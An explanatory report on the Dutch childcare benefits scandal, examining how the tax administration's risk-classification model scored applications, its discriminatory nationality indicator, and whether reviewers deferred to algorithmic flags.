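# Tax officials' deference to algorithmic risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

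## What happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), which spanned roughly 2005 to 2019, the tax administration took childcare benefits back from parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Officials stopped payments and demanded the return of whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, from families who had made a small paperwork mistake or none at all. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

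Much of what went wrong in the scandal began with the design of the childcare benefit, although many accounts present the scandal as the work of an algorithm. The Benefits Office, the part of the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration that paid and recovered benefits, was already demanding large repayments from parents before it had a risk-classification model. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff would check by hand.

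### A benefit paid first and checked later

Working parents in the Netherlands pay a childcare centre or a childminder, and the state covers part of the hourly rate, from about a third for high incomes to nearly all of it for the lowest. Childcare benefit is one of four such payments; the others help with rent, health insurance and the cost of raising a child. The four together reach about nine million people and cost some €19 billion a year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law"), the report of its inquiry into the scandal. The Tweede Kamer is the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

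Under a 2005 law, parents applied with an estimate of their household income and childcare use, and the Benefits Office paid a monthly advance based on that estimate. After the year ended, the office recalculated the benefit using the actual figures, then paid any shortfall or reclaimed any excess. It could not fully verify income that parents had not yet earned, so it had to do most of its checking after paying. The law also made applicants responsible for every figure and for reporting every change in work, housing or family during the year.

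Honest parents often estimated their income incorrectly. Those on zero-hours contracts could only guess at a year's earnings. "Income" also meant taxable income as the tax administration defined it, and many applicants understood the word differently. Between 2006 and 2011, the benefits office had to reclaim money on an average of one in three of the seven to eight million benefits it paid out, so an overpayment was weak evidence of dishonesty. In 2013, the state secretary for finance told parliament that roughly 8% of the €1.2 billion the office was then trying to recover had to do with fraud or improper use, and that the rest was the ordinary correction of advances that had been too high.

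Childcare benefit carried far more risk for parents than the other three benefits. It was the only one on which a reclaim could exceed €5,000. Most families who received it had fairly high incomes and drew no other benefit, but 9% drew all four, and these were the poorest. Since the state paid a larger share of their childcare costs, they also had the most to pay back. Parents who used a childminder also relied on a childminding agency to handle the payments and records, and if the agency made an error, the office reclaimed the money from the parents.

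The cabinet chose the tax administration to run the childcare benefit because it held income data and had experience with mass processing. According to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry, the cabinet knew beforehand that the tax administration was unfamiliar with the people who would claim, and that paying out benefits was an unusual task for an organisation built to collect money. The computer systems soon failed to cope, and a million households received their benefit late, in part or not at all. The office had about eight million payments to make each month and could not check them all, so it chose to pay quickly. Settlement then fell behind. A wrong figure from one year carried over automatically into the next, and a parent could receive a repayment demand years later that had grown each year, in some cases to more than €100,000.

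The law offered little relief from such a demand. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, had urged the cabinet to include a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions when a rule had cruel results. The cabinet left it out. When a parent had not fully met a condition, the office reclaimed the whole benefit instead of the part in doubt. Sander Veldhuizen, a policy official at the Ministry of Social Affairs, told the 2024 inquiry that the system had a serious design flaw. He said its makers had borrowed provisional payments from income tax, where later corrections do little damage, and used them for sums so large that this was no longer true.

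### From the "Bulgarian fraud" to the fall of the cabinet

Concern about misuse of childcare benefit predates the risk model. Spending rose much faster than expected after 2005, especially on childminders, and the law did not tie the hours of childcare parents could claim to the hours they worked. The government's response included fraud control and, in 2010, a tighter law, which still did not link claimable hours to working hours.

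In April 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws changed the political mood by revealing, from a confidential police report, that Bulgarians had claimed Dutch benefits through false addresses. On 21 April the television programme *Brandpunt* showed how the fraud worked. A criminal organisation paid people to register as residents, open a Dutch bank account and apply. The office paid at once and checked afterwards, by which time the claimants had gone home. They had claimed health and rent benefit, not childcare benefit. The known loss was about €4 million over six years, but the government responded on a much larger scale. A ministerial committee on fraud began work in June, the tax administration set up its CAF team to look for childcare agencies that organised fraud, and in September the cabinet sent parliament a bill with heavier penalties and stronger powers of recovery, which became law on 1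 January 2014. The risk-classification model also went into use in April 2013. Its builders must have started earlier, so the news reports can explain the climate in which staff used the model but not the decision to build it.

In the years that followed, parents lost their benefit and received demands they could not meet. DutchNews.nl's *Wide-ranging inquiry into discredited anti-fraud strategy begins* (2023) describes two cases from the inquiry's public hearings. The tax office ordered Dulce Goncalves-Tavares to repay €200,000 and took part of her wages, which left her with as little as €250 a month for her family. Gerda and Jurgen Deceuninck came under suspicion because they had added an extra half hour of childcare to one claim and deducted it from a later week. They received a demand with no explanation and only later learned that officials had marked them as fraudsters. Their children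 spent nine years in care. As the parents told it, neither case involved a risk score.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in August 2017, and RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* brought it to wider public attention in September 2018. Two parliamentary inquiries with different purposes followed.

The 2020 inquiry had to establish how the fight against fraud in childcare benefit had caused such problems for parents. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

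To find out why, parliament set twelve research questions for the 2024 inquiry. They covered thirty years of fraud policy, with close study of the Benefits Office and the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. One question was what part risk profiles and computer systems played, how well they worked, what unwanted effects they had and whether they discriminated. The committee could demand internal memos and e-mails. By the time its hearings opened in September 2023, it had spoken to more than a hundred victims and requested 700,000 documents, DutchNews.nl reported. Its main conclusion, in February 2024, was that cabinet and parliament had failed, the Benefits Office had acted unlawfully and the courts had not protected people, and that the patterns behind these failures still existed.

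Neither committee set out to study how individual officials decided what to do with a flagged file, and none of the twelve questions covers it. The evidence on this point is therefore incidental, and it is patchier than the volume of official documents suggests.

### Who counts as a victim

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate parents, it expected several thousand victims. Close to 70,000 people have since received a decision on their case. The latest full official count is in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), written answers that the state secretary for finance gave in March 2026.

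| Compensation scheme, to the end of 2025 | |
| --- | --- |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Minimum payment to a recognised parent | €30,000 |
| Average payment after full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Compensation paid under the main scheme | over €1.7 billion |
| Total cost of the whole recovery operation | about €6.9 billion |

About 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum after their full assessment, and nearly 1,900 received more than €90,000. The number of recognised victims should not change much now, because officials had finished almost every assessment by the end of 2025. They still had 8,703 formal objections open at that date, but objections rarely lead to recognition. Only 92 parents had gained it that way by 9 March 2026.

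Compensation for further damage, such as lost income, has been the slow part. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for it and about 3,300 had an outcome. The cabinet aims to finish by the end of 2027. In September it warned that it might miss that date because the foundation that handles many of these claims was closing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). More people may also become entitled to compensation. On 3 December 2026, three members of parliament questioned the government about a judgment in which the district court of The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one recognised parent (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

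There is also a serious dispute over whether the count is far too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had never been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on seven people close to the operation and on internal e-mails and memos. The government had decided that the Benefits Office acted with bias if it stopped a parent's benefit without first sending a "stop letter", because the parent then had no chance to answer the suspicion. Many parents qualified for compensation on that ground, but officials warned from the start that the office's own records showed letters to many of them. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries knew of the records and blocked their use.

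The Government Audit Service, the state's internal auditor, examined the records early in 2026 and had no doubt about their accuracy. That supports the core of NRC's story, though the figure of 20,000 still comes from the newspaper's sources. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure. It said nobody could give a sound number without reassessing every file. It also said the government had chosen to believe the parents because people widely assumed at the outset that the letter records were incomplete. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that the government will not ask for the money back. If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 parents met the government's own test.

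Both numbers are counts of parents whom the state treated wrongly, or decided to regard as wrongly treated, regardless of how their cases first reached an official. They therefore don't show how many people the model flagged, and dividing one by the other would not show how often a flag led to harm.

### What it would mean for an official to defer

Deference here means acting on a signal about a case without testing whether the signal is right for that case. Psychologists and scholars of public administration have described two narrower patterns. Automation bias is reliance on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a reviewer sees a valid childcare contract but still rejects the claim because the computer rated it risky. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. For example, an official would trust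 a high score for a parent with a foreign surname but dismiss the same score for someone else. The two patterns call for different remedies because hiding the score would help against automation bias but would not remove the stereotype.

It also matters whether the official saw a flag, a risk score or a label. A flag shows only that the system selected a case for manual review, and the reviewer may not know why. A risk score is the model's output for one application, a number from 0 (low risk) to 1 (high risk). A label is a judgement about a person. The most serious label in this affair was "intent or gross negligence", which the office used as grounds for refusing a parent a personal repayment plan. The Ministry of Finance maintains that ordinary reviewers never saw the score, although other teams did receive it. If so, ordinary reviewers cannot have deferred to a high score. They could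 still have assumed that something was wrong with a file because it had been sent to them, and a colleague who handled the case later could have accepted a label that nobody had properly investigated.

Officials may fail to question a case for reasons other than deference to an algorithm. An official who believes the law demands full repayment may check a file carefully, find one missing signature and reclaim everything. Another may skip a check because a superior has ruled it out. If NRC's sources are right, this happened with the stop letters in the compensation scheme, where no algorithm was involved. In the records, both outcomes would look like deference to an algorithm. A flag followed by a ruinous demand is therefore not enough to show that the model overrode anyone's judgement. Showing that would require evidence that Benefits Office staff stopped questioning flagged cases, and that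 they did so because of the model rather than the law, their instructions or a suspicion somebody already held.

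## How did the model score an application?

The risk-classification model estimated how likely an application for childcare or rent benefit was to contain an error. For flagged applications, a reviewer, not the model, decided whether the applicant was entitled to the money. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry concluded that the Benefits Office originally wanted the model to find mistakes but confused mistakes with fraud when it put the model to use. The confusion may have begun earlier, since Gerard Blankestijn, the office's director at the time, testified that the order to the builders covered applications with a higher risk of errors, fraud or both.

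### The monthly run

The Benefits Office turned draft decisions into payments once a month, and it ran the model just before each payment. On 26 November 2021 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the state secretary for finance, sent parliament a long description of the process. A second letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) followed on 8 December. Together they give these steps:

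1. The payment system prepared a draft decision for each application, with the benefit for the whole year worked out from what the office knew at that moment.
2. Staff loaded the drafts into the model, along with the income, family situation and rent or childcare costs behind them. They added facts that the drafts lacked, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address.
3. The model gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1, with separate runs for rent benefit and childcare benefit.
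4. A filter took out some of the high scorers: applications in which nothing had changed, those that staff had checked recently, and those with an objection or complaint already under way.
5. The office sent the highest remaining scores to reviewers, as many as they had time for that month. According to the ministry, the reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for the flag.
6. The formal decision waited for the review. A new applicant received nothing in the meantime, sometimes for several months. Someone who already had the benefit kept the old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for.

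The average score was 0.05 and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, so reviewers were dealing with the few that scored unusually high. According to the state secretary, there was no fixed cutoff for review. Whether a given score led to a review depended on the other scores that month and on how many reviewers were available. Neither letter gives the share of errors that reviewers found at each score, so a score of 0.8 cannot be read as an 80% chance of error.

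The office had earlier described the cut-off differently. An employee put it at the 100 highest scores, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the office's use of nationality. The office itself had written that it reviewed, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then topped up the list with the next highest scores. A later official count, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, lists 26,054 childcare benefit reviews from 2014 to 2019, and another 66,828 for rent benefit. The childcare reviews come to about 370 a month, so 100 cannot have been the usual monthly number over the whole period. Even 370 is fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 583,000 households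 that received childcare benefit.

### A pilot that went live over a weekend

The office had tried to rank parents by risk before. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry found a spreadsheet for childcare benefit, based on data from before 2012, that weighed the hours of care, outstanding repayments, the parent's own contribution relative to income and the results of past checks. If a check raised a query, staff could accept the application of a parent with a low total score without asking for documents, but a high score called for intensive treatment. The inquiry did not establish how widely staff used the spreadsheet.

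In 2012 the office began planning to check applications as they came in, which its new computer system had made possible, and it asked Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey for ideas. It chose Deloitte, and on 12 April 2013 the firm presented a method for classifying applications by risk. Four days later the office's managers agreed to develop it as a pilot. On 25 April, four days after the *Brandpunt* broadcast on the Bulgarian fraud, Blankestijn met the head of the tax administration and Paul Veringmeier, who led the office's enforcement team. Because of the uproar over the broadcast, they decided to speed up the work. Staff developed, tested and launched the model as a working tool over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April, within two weeks of the pilot's approval.

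Nobody wrote a functional design or carried out a data protection assessment, which would have examined the risks to the people whose data the model used. Deloitte assumed that this was the office's job. Veringmeier told the inquiry that such assessments did not exist at the time. He said the office had discussed whether it could use data collected for paying benefits to search for errors, and had decided that it could because it had always used the same data for checks after payment. The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. Its managers formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not meet European privacy law. The office did not adopt an assessment until March 2021.

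Sander Koemans, a Deloitte manager who had worked on the model, told the inquiry that the firm had warned the office about the risks of training it too little. He supported this with slides from 2016, in which Deloitte noted that the office was not retraining the model regularly and advised it to add new cases. Deloitte also noted that people in the office lacked understanding of risk scores and that responsibility for the quality of selection was seriously lacking. Meanwhile, the scores were playing a growing part in one-off checks. Because the slides are an internal Deloitte document and the firm has an interest in having given a warning, they are better evidence of what its consultants thought than of what the office heard. The remark about understanding is still relevant to deference, because an official who does not know what a score measures has little basis for doubting it.

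### Training and indicators

Staff trained the model on thousands of past applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. The software looked for differences between the two sets. If errors were more common among parents who lived far from the childcare centre, it set a threshold, say 10 kilometres, and raised the scores of applications above it. The more sharply an indicator distinguished incorrect applications from correct ones, the more it could add to the score. Some values lowered the score because they were typical of correct applications. Each round of training produced a scorecard that listed the points for each value of each indicator, and the office used it to score the month's applications. The State Secretary for Finance acknowledged that the method measured correlation and that nobody had first established why an indicator was associated with errors.

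The model used a few dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, they included the type of care, its distance from home, the applicant's income, age, number of children and benefit debts, and whether the applicant had a partner. The parent's own contribution often weighed heavily, because reviewers had found more errors among parents who paid a small one. In practice, those were parents on low incomes. For rent benefit, one indicator was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because actual rents are specified to the cent, so a round number suggested that the tenant had not copied it from the contract. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the ministry's April 2022 analysis of the model's output, the rent was divisible by ten in 42% of the rent applications that reviewers received and 6% of all rent applications.

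No single indicator could put an application at the top of the ranking. The weights also depended on each other, so if staff removed one indicator, the weights of the others changed. The ministry says it therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one indicator.

Two indicators had to do with origin. One was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the other was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the Dutch government uses to identify people. According to the office's documentation, the age of the number was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was two years among the childcare applicants whom the model selected, compared with 28 years among all recipients.

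The score depended on the examples used to train the model. In 2013 most of these were applications that staff had checked by hand in earlier years, and they included cases from the forerunner of the fraud register, the tax administration's database of people linked to fraud signals. After the launch, staff added the outcomes of reviews that the model had triggered and the outcomes for people on the watchlist, whose every application or change went to manual review. Reviewers also judged some randomly drawn applications, but the state secretary did not say how many.

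### Who scored highest

In November 2019 a committee advising the government on benefits asked the office which applicants the model was selecting. The office took the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year and compared those applicants with everyone else.

| Characteristic | 1,000 highest scores | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
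| Has Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least three children in childcare | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives more than 10 km from the childcare | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Nearly four in five of the highest scorers were Dutch citizens, and the gaps for income and single parenthood were much wider than the gap for nationality. Given the share who were single parents and the share with household incomes under €20,000, at least 69% of the group must have been both.

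The people whom reviewers checked were not quite the same as the highest scorers in one month, because the filter and the shortage of staff affected which files were reviewed. For its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the ministry compared the applicants whose files reviewers had handled with all recipients from 2015 to 2019, and found much the same pattern. Of the childcare applicants under review, 79% had Dutch nationality, against 96% of all recipients, and 23% had a partner, against 86%. Their average income was €14,948, against €38,485. The ministry attributed part of this to the benefit itself, since people on low incomes receive the largest amounts and can face the largest repayments. That is a fair point, but the State Secretary for Finance still could not rule out that bias had entered the model or its use.

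The Tweede Kamer's inquiry printed the same table and captioned it as part of the high-amount check. That check was separate and much simpler. It sent benefits to manual review if they exceeded a yearly limit, which the inquiry gives as €20,000. The tax administration had first used the method for VAT. For childcare benefit, it tended to pick out poor parents because the state paid nearly all of their costs.

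The figures almost certainly describe the model. The high-amount check produced no scores that could be ranked into a top 1,000, and the ministry identified the table as model output in December 2021 and April 2022. The amounts also differ. Before review, the average childcare benefit in the files the model flagged was just under €10,000, half the limit for the high-amount check. The confusion may go back to the state secretary's letter of 26 November, which mentioned the model and the high-amount check together when it introduced the figures. The Tweede Kamer's committee did not change the caption when it issued corrections in April 2024. Its only clarification of the chapter concerned what it had meant by the CAF team. The two selections reached overlapping kinds of parents and used the same code to prepare the data, but the high-amount check did not use the model's scores.

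The inquiry also found a draft points system, from July 2010, for ranking the applications that the high-amount check had picked out. A foreign nationality added 10 points, and Nigerian or Dominican nationality 30. Single parents received 5 points, residents of a "risky" postcode 10, people already under suspicion 20 and people in debt restructuring 50. Savings or a high income subtracted 50. The draft was an example attached to a memo, and the inquiry did not show that staff ever applied it. It is evidence of what some officials found suspicious three years before the model existed, but it was not the model's scorecard. The inquiry's summary lists postcode area among the indicators, but the ministry stated in 2022 that the model had no indicator for where someone lived, so the summary may have confused the two.

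### The nationality indicator and the fine

The nationality indicator counted applicants with dual nationality as Dutch if one of their nationalities was Dutch. Applicants without Dutch nationality scored a "no", which raised their risk score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën said the indicator was included because the Bulgarian fraud was in the news as staff built the model, and because staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality had more trouble with the forms and made more mistakes. The first reason is weak for childcare benefit, since the Bulgarian claimants had applied for health and rent benefit. The second justified offering those applicants help as much as it justified checking them. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the rules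 were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effect.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its investigation after a tip-off in 2017. In July of that year the tax administration told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks on childcare benefit. The office's director did not admit that this was wrong until April 2019. In its 2020 report the authority found the model's nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. People without Dutch nationality can also be entitled to the benefit, for example as EU citizens registered with a municipality or as holders of a valid residence permit. The authority argued that an indicator covering all of these grounds would have been more informative about entitlement and distinguished less by nationality, so the office did not need the cruder one. This reasoning did not depend on whether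 nationality predicted errors. The authority could document the violation only from March 2016 to October 2018. The office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had no records of the model's training before March 2016.

On 25 November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister of finance €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Of this, €1 million was for the indicator, €1 million for the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud, and €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The minister had already accepted the findings and conceded that the indicator had no objective basis.

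### How strict checking can teach a false difference

A model trained on the reviews it triggered may reinforce its earlier risk scores. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry held that this had happened, because the office kept selecting the same groups. But selecting one group more often is not enough to cause the problem, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose 10% of the applications in each of two groups, A and B, contain a real error. The office draws 900 files at random from group A and 100 from group B.

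| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files under review | 900 | 100 |
| Files with a real error | 90 | 10 |
| Marked incorrect, same standard for both | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Marked incorrect, stricter standard for A | 270 (30%) | 10 (10%) |

If reviewers apply the same standard to everyone, group A supplies nine times as many incorrect examples as group B, but also nine times as many correct ones (810 against 90). The rate of incorrect examples is 10% in both groups, so software that compares rates finds no difference between them.

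Now suppose that reviewers ask parents in group A for every receipt from the past year and parents in group B for a single contract. In group A they find the same 90 errors, plus 180 files with a missing signature or a small unpaid bill, and they mark all 270 as incorrect. Group A looks three times as risky as group B, although the true error rates are identical. The next run therefore sends more of group A to review, and because the reviewers are as strict as before, the new examples show the same pattern as the old ones.

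Random sampling would not fix this problem in how reviewers check files, because it corrects only for who gets checked. If the office drew 500 files from each group but kept its two standards, it would still record 150 incorrect files in group A and 50 in group B, the same false ratio.

The example assumes a random draw within each group, but the model's first training set included cases from a fraud database. Those cases were not random, because somebody had a reason, or a prejudice, for reporting the people involved. If informants report one group more readily, that group will be over-represented among the incorrect examples even when reviewers treat everyone alike.

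Several signs suggest that the office's standards could vary. The spreadsheet from before 2013 prescribed lighter treatment for low-risk parents. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën wrote that reviewers under the model decided for themselves whether to ask for a few documents or for complete evidence over a longer period. Until October 2019, the office could treat a whole application as incorrect because a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. Some "errors" were the office's own, since it sometimes lost or misfiled parents' proof. The *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* records 10,181 reviews that ended with the office stopping childcare benefit. In 6,699 of them, the office had asked for documents but never sent a reminder. If staff then entered those files as examples of incorrect applications,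 the model was partly learning to recognise people who don't answer official letters.

Neither the ministry nor the inquiry measured whether reviewers were stricter with some groups than with others, so the loop is plausible but unproven. The history of the nationality indicator is some evidence against it. A runaway loop should have increased the indicator's weight. According to the state secretary, the weight instead shrank as more correct applications came in from people without Dutch nationality, until staff dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. This doesn't rule out a loop, because another indicator, such as the age of the citizen service number, could have taken over its role. The model's 26,054 childcare reviews concerned 20,022 people, so it did not send the same parents back to reviewers very often. Where parents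 faced repeated checks, the watchlist and the high-amount check were probably more responsible than the model.

### Did the office test the model and keep it up to date?

The ministry and the inquiry contradict each other on the quality of the model. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën wrote that staff had tested the indicators in 2013 for statistical links with correct and incorrect applications, and had used only those with predictive value. The Staatssecretaris also wrote that the weights kept adjusting as new examples came in. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry concluded that nobody had tested the indicators for validity or reliability, and it relied on Deloitte's evidence that training was irregular.

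The disagreement is partly about what counts as a test. Training a model of this type involves measuring how strongly each indicator is associated with the label "incorrect", so some testing in that narrow sense must have taken place. The state secretary's letters mention evaluations of the model's technical performance, the reviews and the proceeds, but no study of whether the label marked real errors. The state secretary admitted that the office had not thought enough about the purpose of the model and its output as a whole, and had only really done so at the end of 2019.

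The best evidence on retraining is the eight scorecards that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained, dated March, June, September and December 2016, August 2017, May and October 2018, and April 2019. If the set is complete, the office retrained the model every three months in 2016 and every five to nine months after that. That is more often than Deloitte's slides suggest, but well short of the constant adjustment that the state secretary described.

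The inquiry tried to reconstruct the model and failed. The ministry supplied program files for the scorecards from 2014 to 2019 but only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019. It did not supply the input, the model itself or the results of the monthly runs. The committee could not tell how the training cases related to the scores, so it could neither confirm nor refute the ministry's account. The inquiry states that the indicators had no statistical basis, but its evidence shows only that the ministry did not provide one.

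The review results don't show how well the model chose its cases either. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 63% of the childcare cases that it flagged, but the ministry has given no comparable figure for randomly drawn applications. The 63% also probably includes many parents whose only fault was not answering a letter.

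## What did officials do with a flagged case?

A flag affected the payment before anyone looked at the file. Suppose a parent who already receives childcare benefit reports that her child will attend an extra day each week, and the model flags the change. The office withholds the increase, but the childcare centre bills her for the extra day, so she has to pay the difference herself until a reviewer deals with her file.

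The Benefits Office's IST teams reviewed flagged claims, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the office's own study of what followed a flag. IST stands for *intensief subjectgericht toezicht*, roughly "intensive supervision of individuals". The reviewers checked each claim against the conditions in the law. For childcare benefit, they checked whether the parents worked enough hours, had paid their own share of the bill and used a registered childcare provider.

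### Asking for proof

The ministry's accounts of when reviewers asked for documents do not quite agree. In November 2021 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën wrote that reviewers did so after finding something wrong. Two weeks later the Staatssecretaris described the request as the normal next step once a file reached a team. This matters for deference because reviewers who asked everyone on the list for proof would have been acting on the flag alone, while looking for an error first would have tested it at least a little.

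According to the *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, reviewers sent a letter asking for documents in 18,306 of the 26,054 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or 70%. In the other 30%, they decided without one. The office's records do not show what prompted each letter.

In 7,946 cases the parent sent no evidence in reply. Reviewers sent only 4,407 reminders in total, so in at least 3,539 of those cases the parent received no reminder and the reviewer went straight on to lowering or stopping the benefit. This fits a policy that predated the model. In a supervision plan from January 2011, which the Tweede Kamer quotes, the office's policy staff wrote that they would question people less often beforehand and that more people would have to object afterwards.

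Parents who did reply could still lose their benefit, because staff sometimes failed to record the documents properly and the reviewer then corrected the claim as if the parent had sent nothing. The state secretary acknowledged that these corrections were wrong but gave no figure for them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who tried to find out what was missing often got no answer. Amnesty's evidence for this comes mainly from the 2020 inquiry and the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on 232 families. It is good evidence of how the office treated parents it suspected, but weaker for parents whom only the model had flagged.

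### What did the reviewer know?

The ministry says that reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for the flag. Withholding the score helps prevent what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number seen before making a judgement. A reviewer might take a late payment as a sign of fraud after reading a score of 0.93, but overlook the same payment after reading 0.15.

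Still, reviewers had good reason to think that a file in their queue was suspect. The ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* found the review tasks under the heading "high risk" in the office's system, but it did not report whether reviewers could see that heading. If they could, they knew that a file was among the riskiest, though not its exact score. Even without the heading, experience would have taught them to expect errors, since most of the childcare files they received from the model ended in a lower benefit.

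Withholding the reason for a high score from reviewers is harder to defend. Suppose the model raised a parent's score because the childcare centre was 15 kilometres from her home. A reviewer who knew this could ask about the distance, learn that the centre was next to her workplace and set that concern aside. Without the reason, reviewers could not test the suspicion and had to look for anything that might be wrong. The more documents they asked for, the more likely it was that one would be missing.

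Showing reviewers the reason for a high score would not always have helped, because many of the indicators were not errors they could check. Learning that a parent scored high because she was single and had a low income would have brought a reviewer no closer to finding a mistake, and might have made them quicker to believe there was one. That would have invited selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

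Amnesty International considers the same arrangement a serious defect. It calls the model a "black box" because the official had no information about why an application had scored high, and argues that this made it impossible to hold the office to account. Unlike the ministry, Amnesty does not say that the official was also unaware of the score itself. The two accounts are not independent, because Amnesty relied on the data protection authority's 2020 report, which drew on information from the office. Amnesty also notes that the office approved low-scoring applications automatically. The office therefore acted on low scores too, without an official checking whether they were right.

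The ministry's assurance about the score has a gap. In April 2022 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported that a screening team, which assessed signs of misuse, had added the model's scores to its assessments. The team could pass that information to manual reviewers in the IST teams, which handled the model's monthly selection. A reviewer could therefore have worked on most files without a score but received one with another file. The ministry has not established how often this happened. Four months before the April report, it had also wrongly told parliament that the Benefits Office's CAF investigations did not use the model. Its statement about ordinary reviewers may well be right, but it rests largely on the office's own description of its process.

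Reviewers could also see the applicant's nationality. The Tweede Kamer, citing the data protection authority, reports that staff looked at it in the payment system when they assessed flagged drafts. They had a legitimate use for it, because applicants without Dutch nationality needed a right of residence to qualify. But hiding the score still left reviewers with the information most likely to trigger a stereotype. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that staff found no mention of nationality in the files they sampled, and that the office concluded it had played no part in the reviews. That conclusion goes too far, because a reviewer could look up a nationality and be influenced by it without writing anything down.

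### An earlier plan to show staff the score

Before it had the risk-classification model, the office's enforcement department worked on a scoring system that would have affected reviewers much more directly. The system was a spreadsheet called *Risicomodel profiling KOT* (KOT is the Dutch abbreviation for childcare benefit), which the Tweede Kamer's inquiry found. Its score determined how thoroughly staff could check a file, not which files they checked. Accepting a low scorer's claim without documents counted as "justified trust", and parents could lower their score by good behaviour, such as filing correct applications.

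An official who followed this system would have deferred to the score as a matter of procedure. Wrong scores would also have been hard to discover. Staff would have found few errors among low scorers, having asked them for so little, and these results would have seemed to confirm the scores.

The inquiry did not establish that anyone used the spreadsheet. It presented the system as one of the department's attempts to identify parents who were likely to break the rules, and described only what staff could do with the scores. The spreadsheet is therefore evidence that some officials wanted to use a score to decide how much proof a parent had to provide, but it does not show that reviewers worked this way, either before 2013 or with the later model.

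### How often did a review lower the benefit?

The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published by the ministry in April 2022, gives a total of about 92,000 reviews of 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019, for childcare and rent benefit together. It omits 2013 because the records were too incomplete. It has no breakdown by year and no correction rates, so it cannot show what officials did with flagged cases. The outcomes became public in January 2024 in the *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, again only as totals for the six years.

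| Result of the review, 2014–2019 | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 (7%) | 4,115 (6%) |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 (30%) | 17,380 (26%) |
| Benefit lowered | 6,155 (24%) | 19,186 (29%) |
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 (39%) | 26,069 (39%) |
| All reviews | 26,054 | 66,828 |

Officials carried out an average of about 4,300 childcare reviews a year, though the annual number may have varied a lot. In 37% of the reviews, they left the benefit unchanged or raised it. Those parents had waited for money they were entitled to, or had asked for too little.

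The available figures don't show how much the model added, because they leave out how often reviewers lowered or stopped the benefit for randomly drawn applications. If that rate had also been 60%, the model would have been useless for finding errors, while a rate of 10% would have made it very good at finding applications for which reviewers would lower or stop the benefit. The office could probably have made the comparison, since reviewers did judge some random applications during these years.

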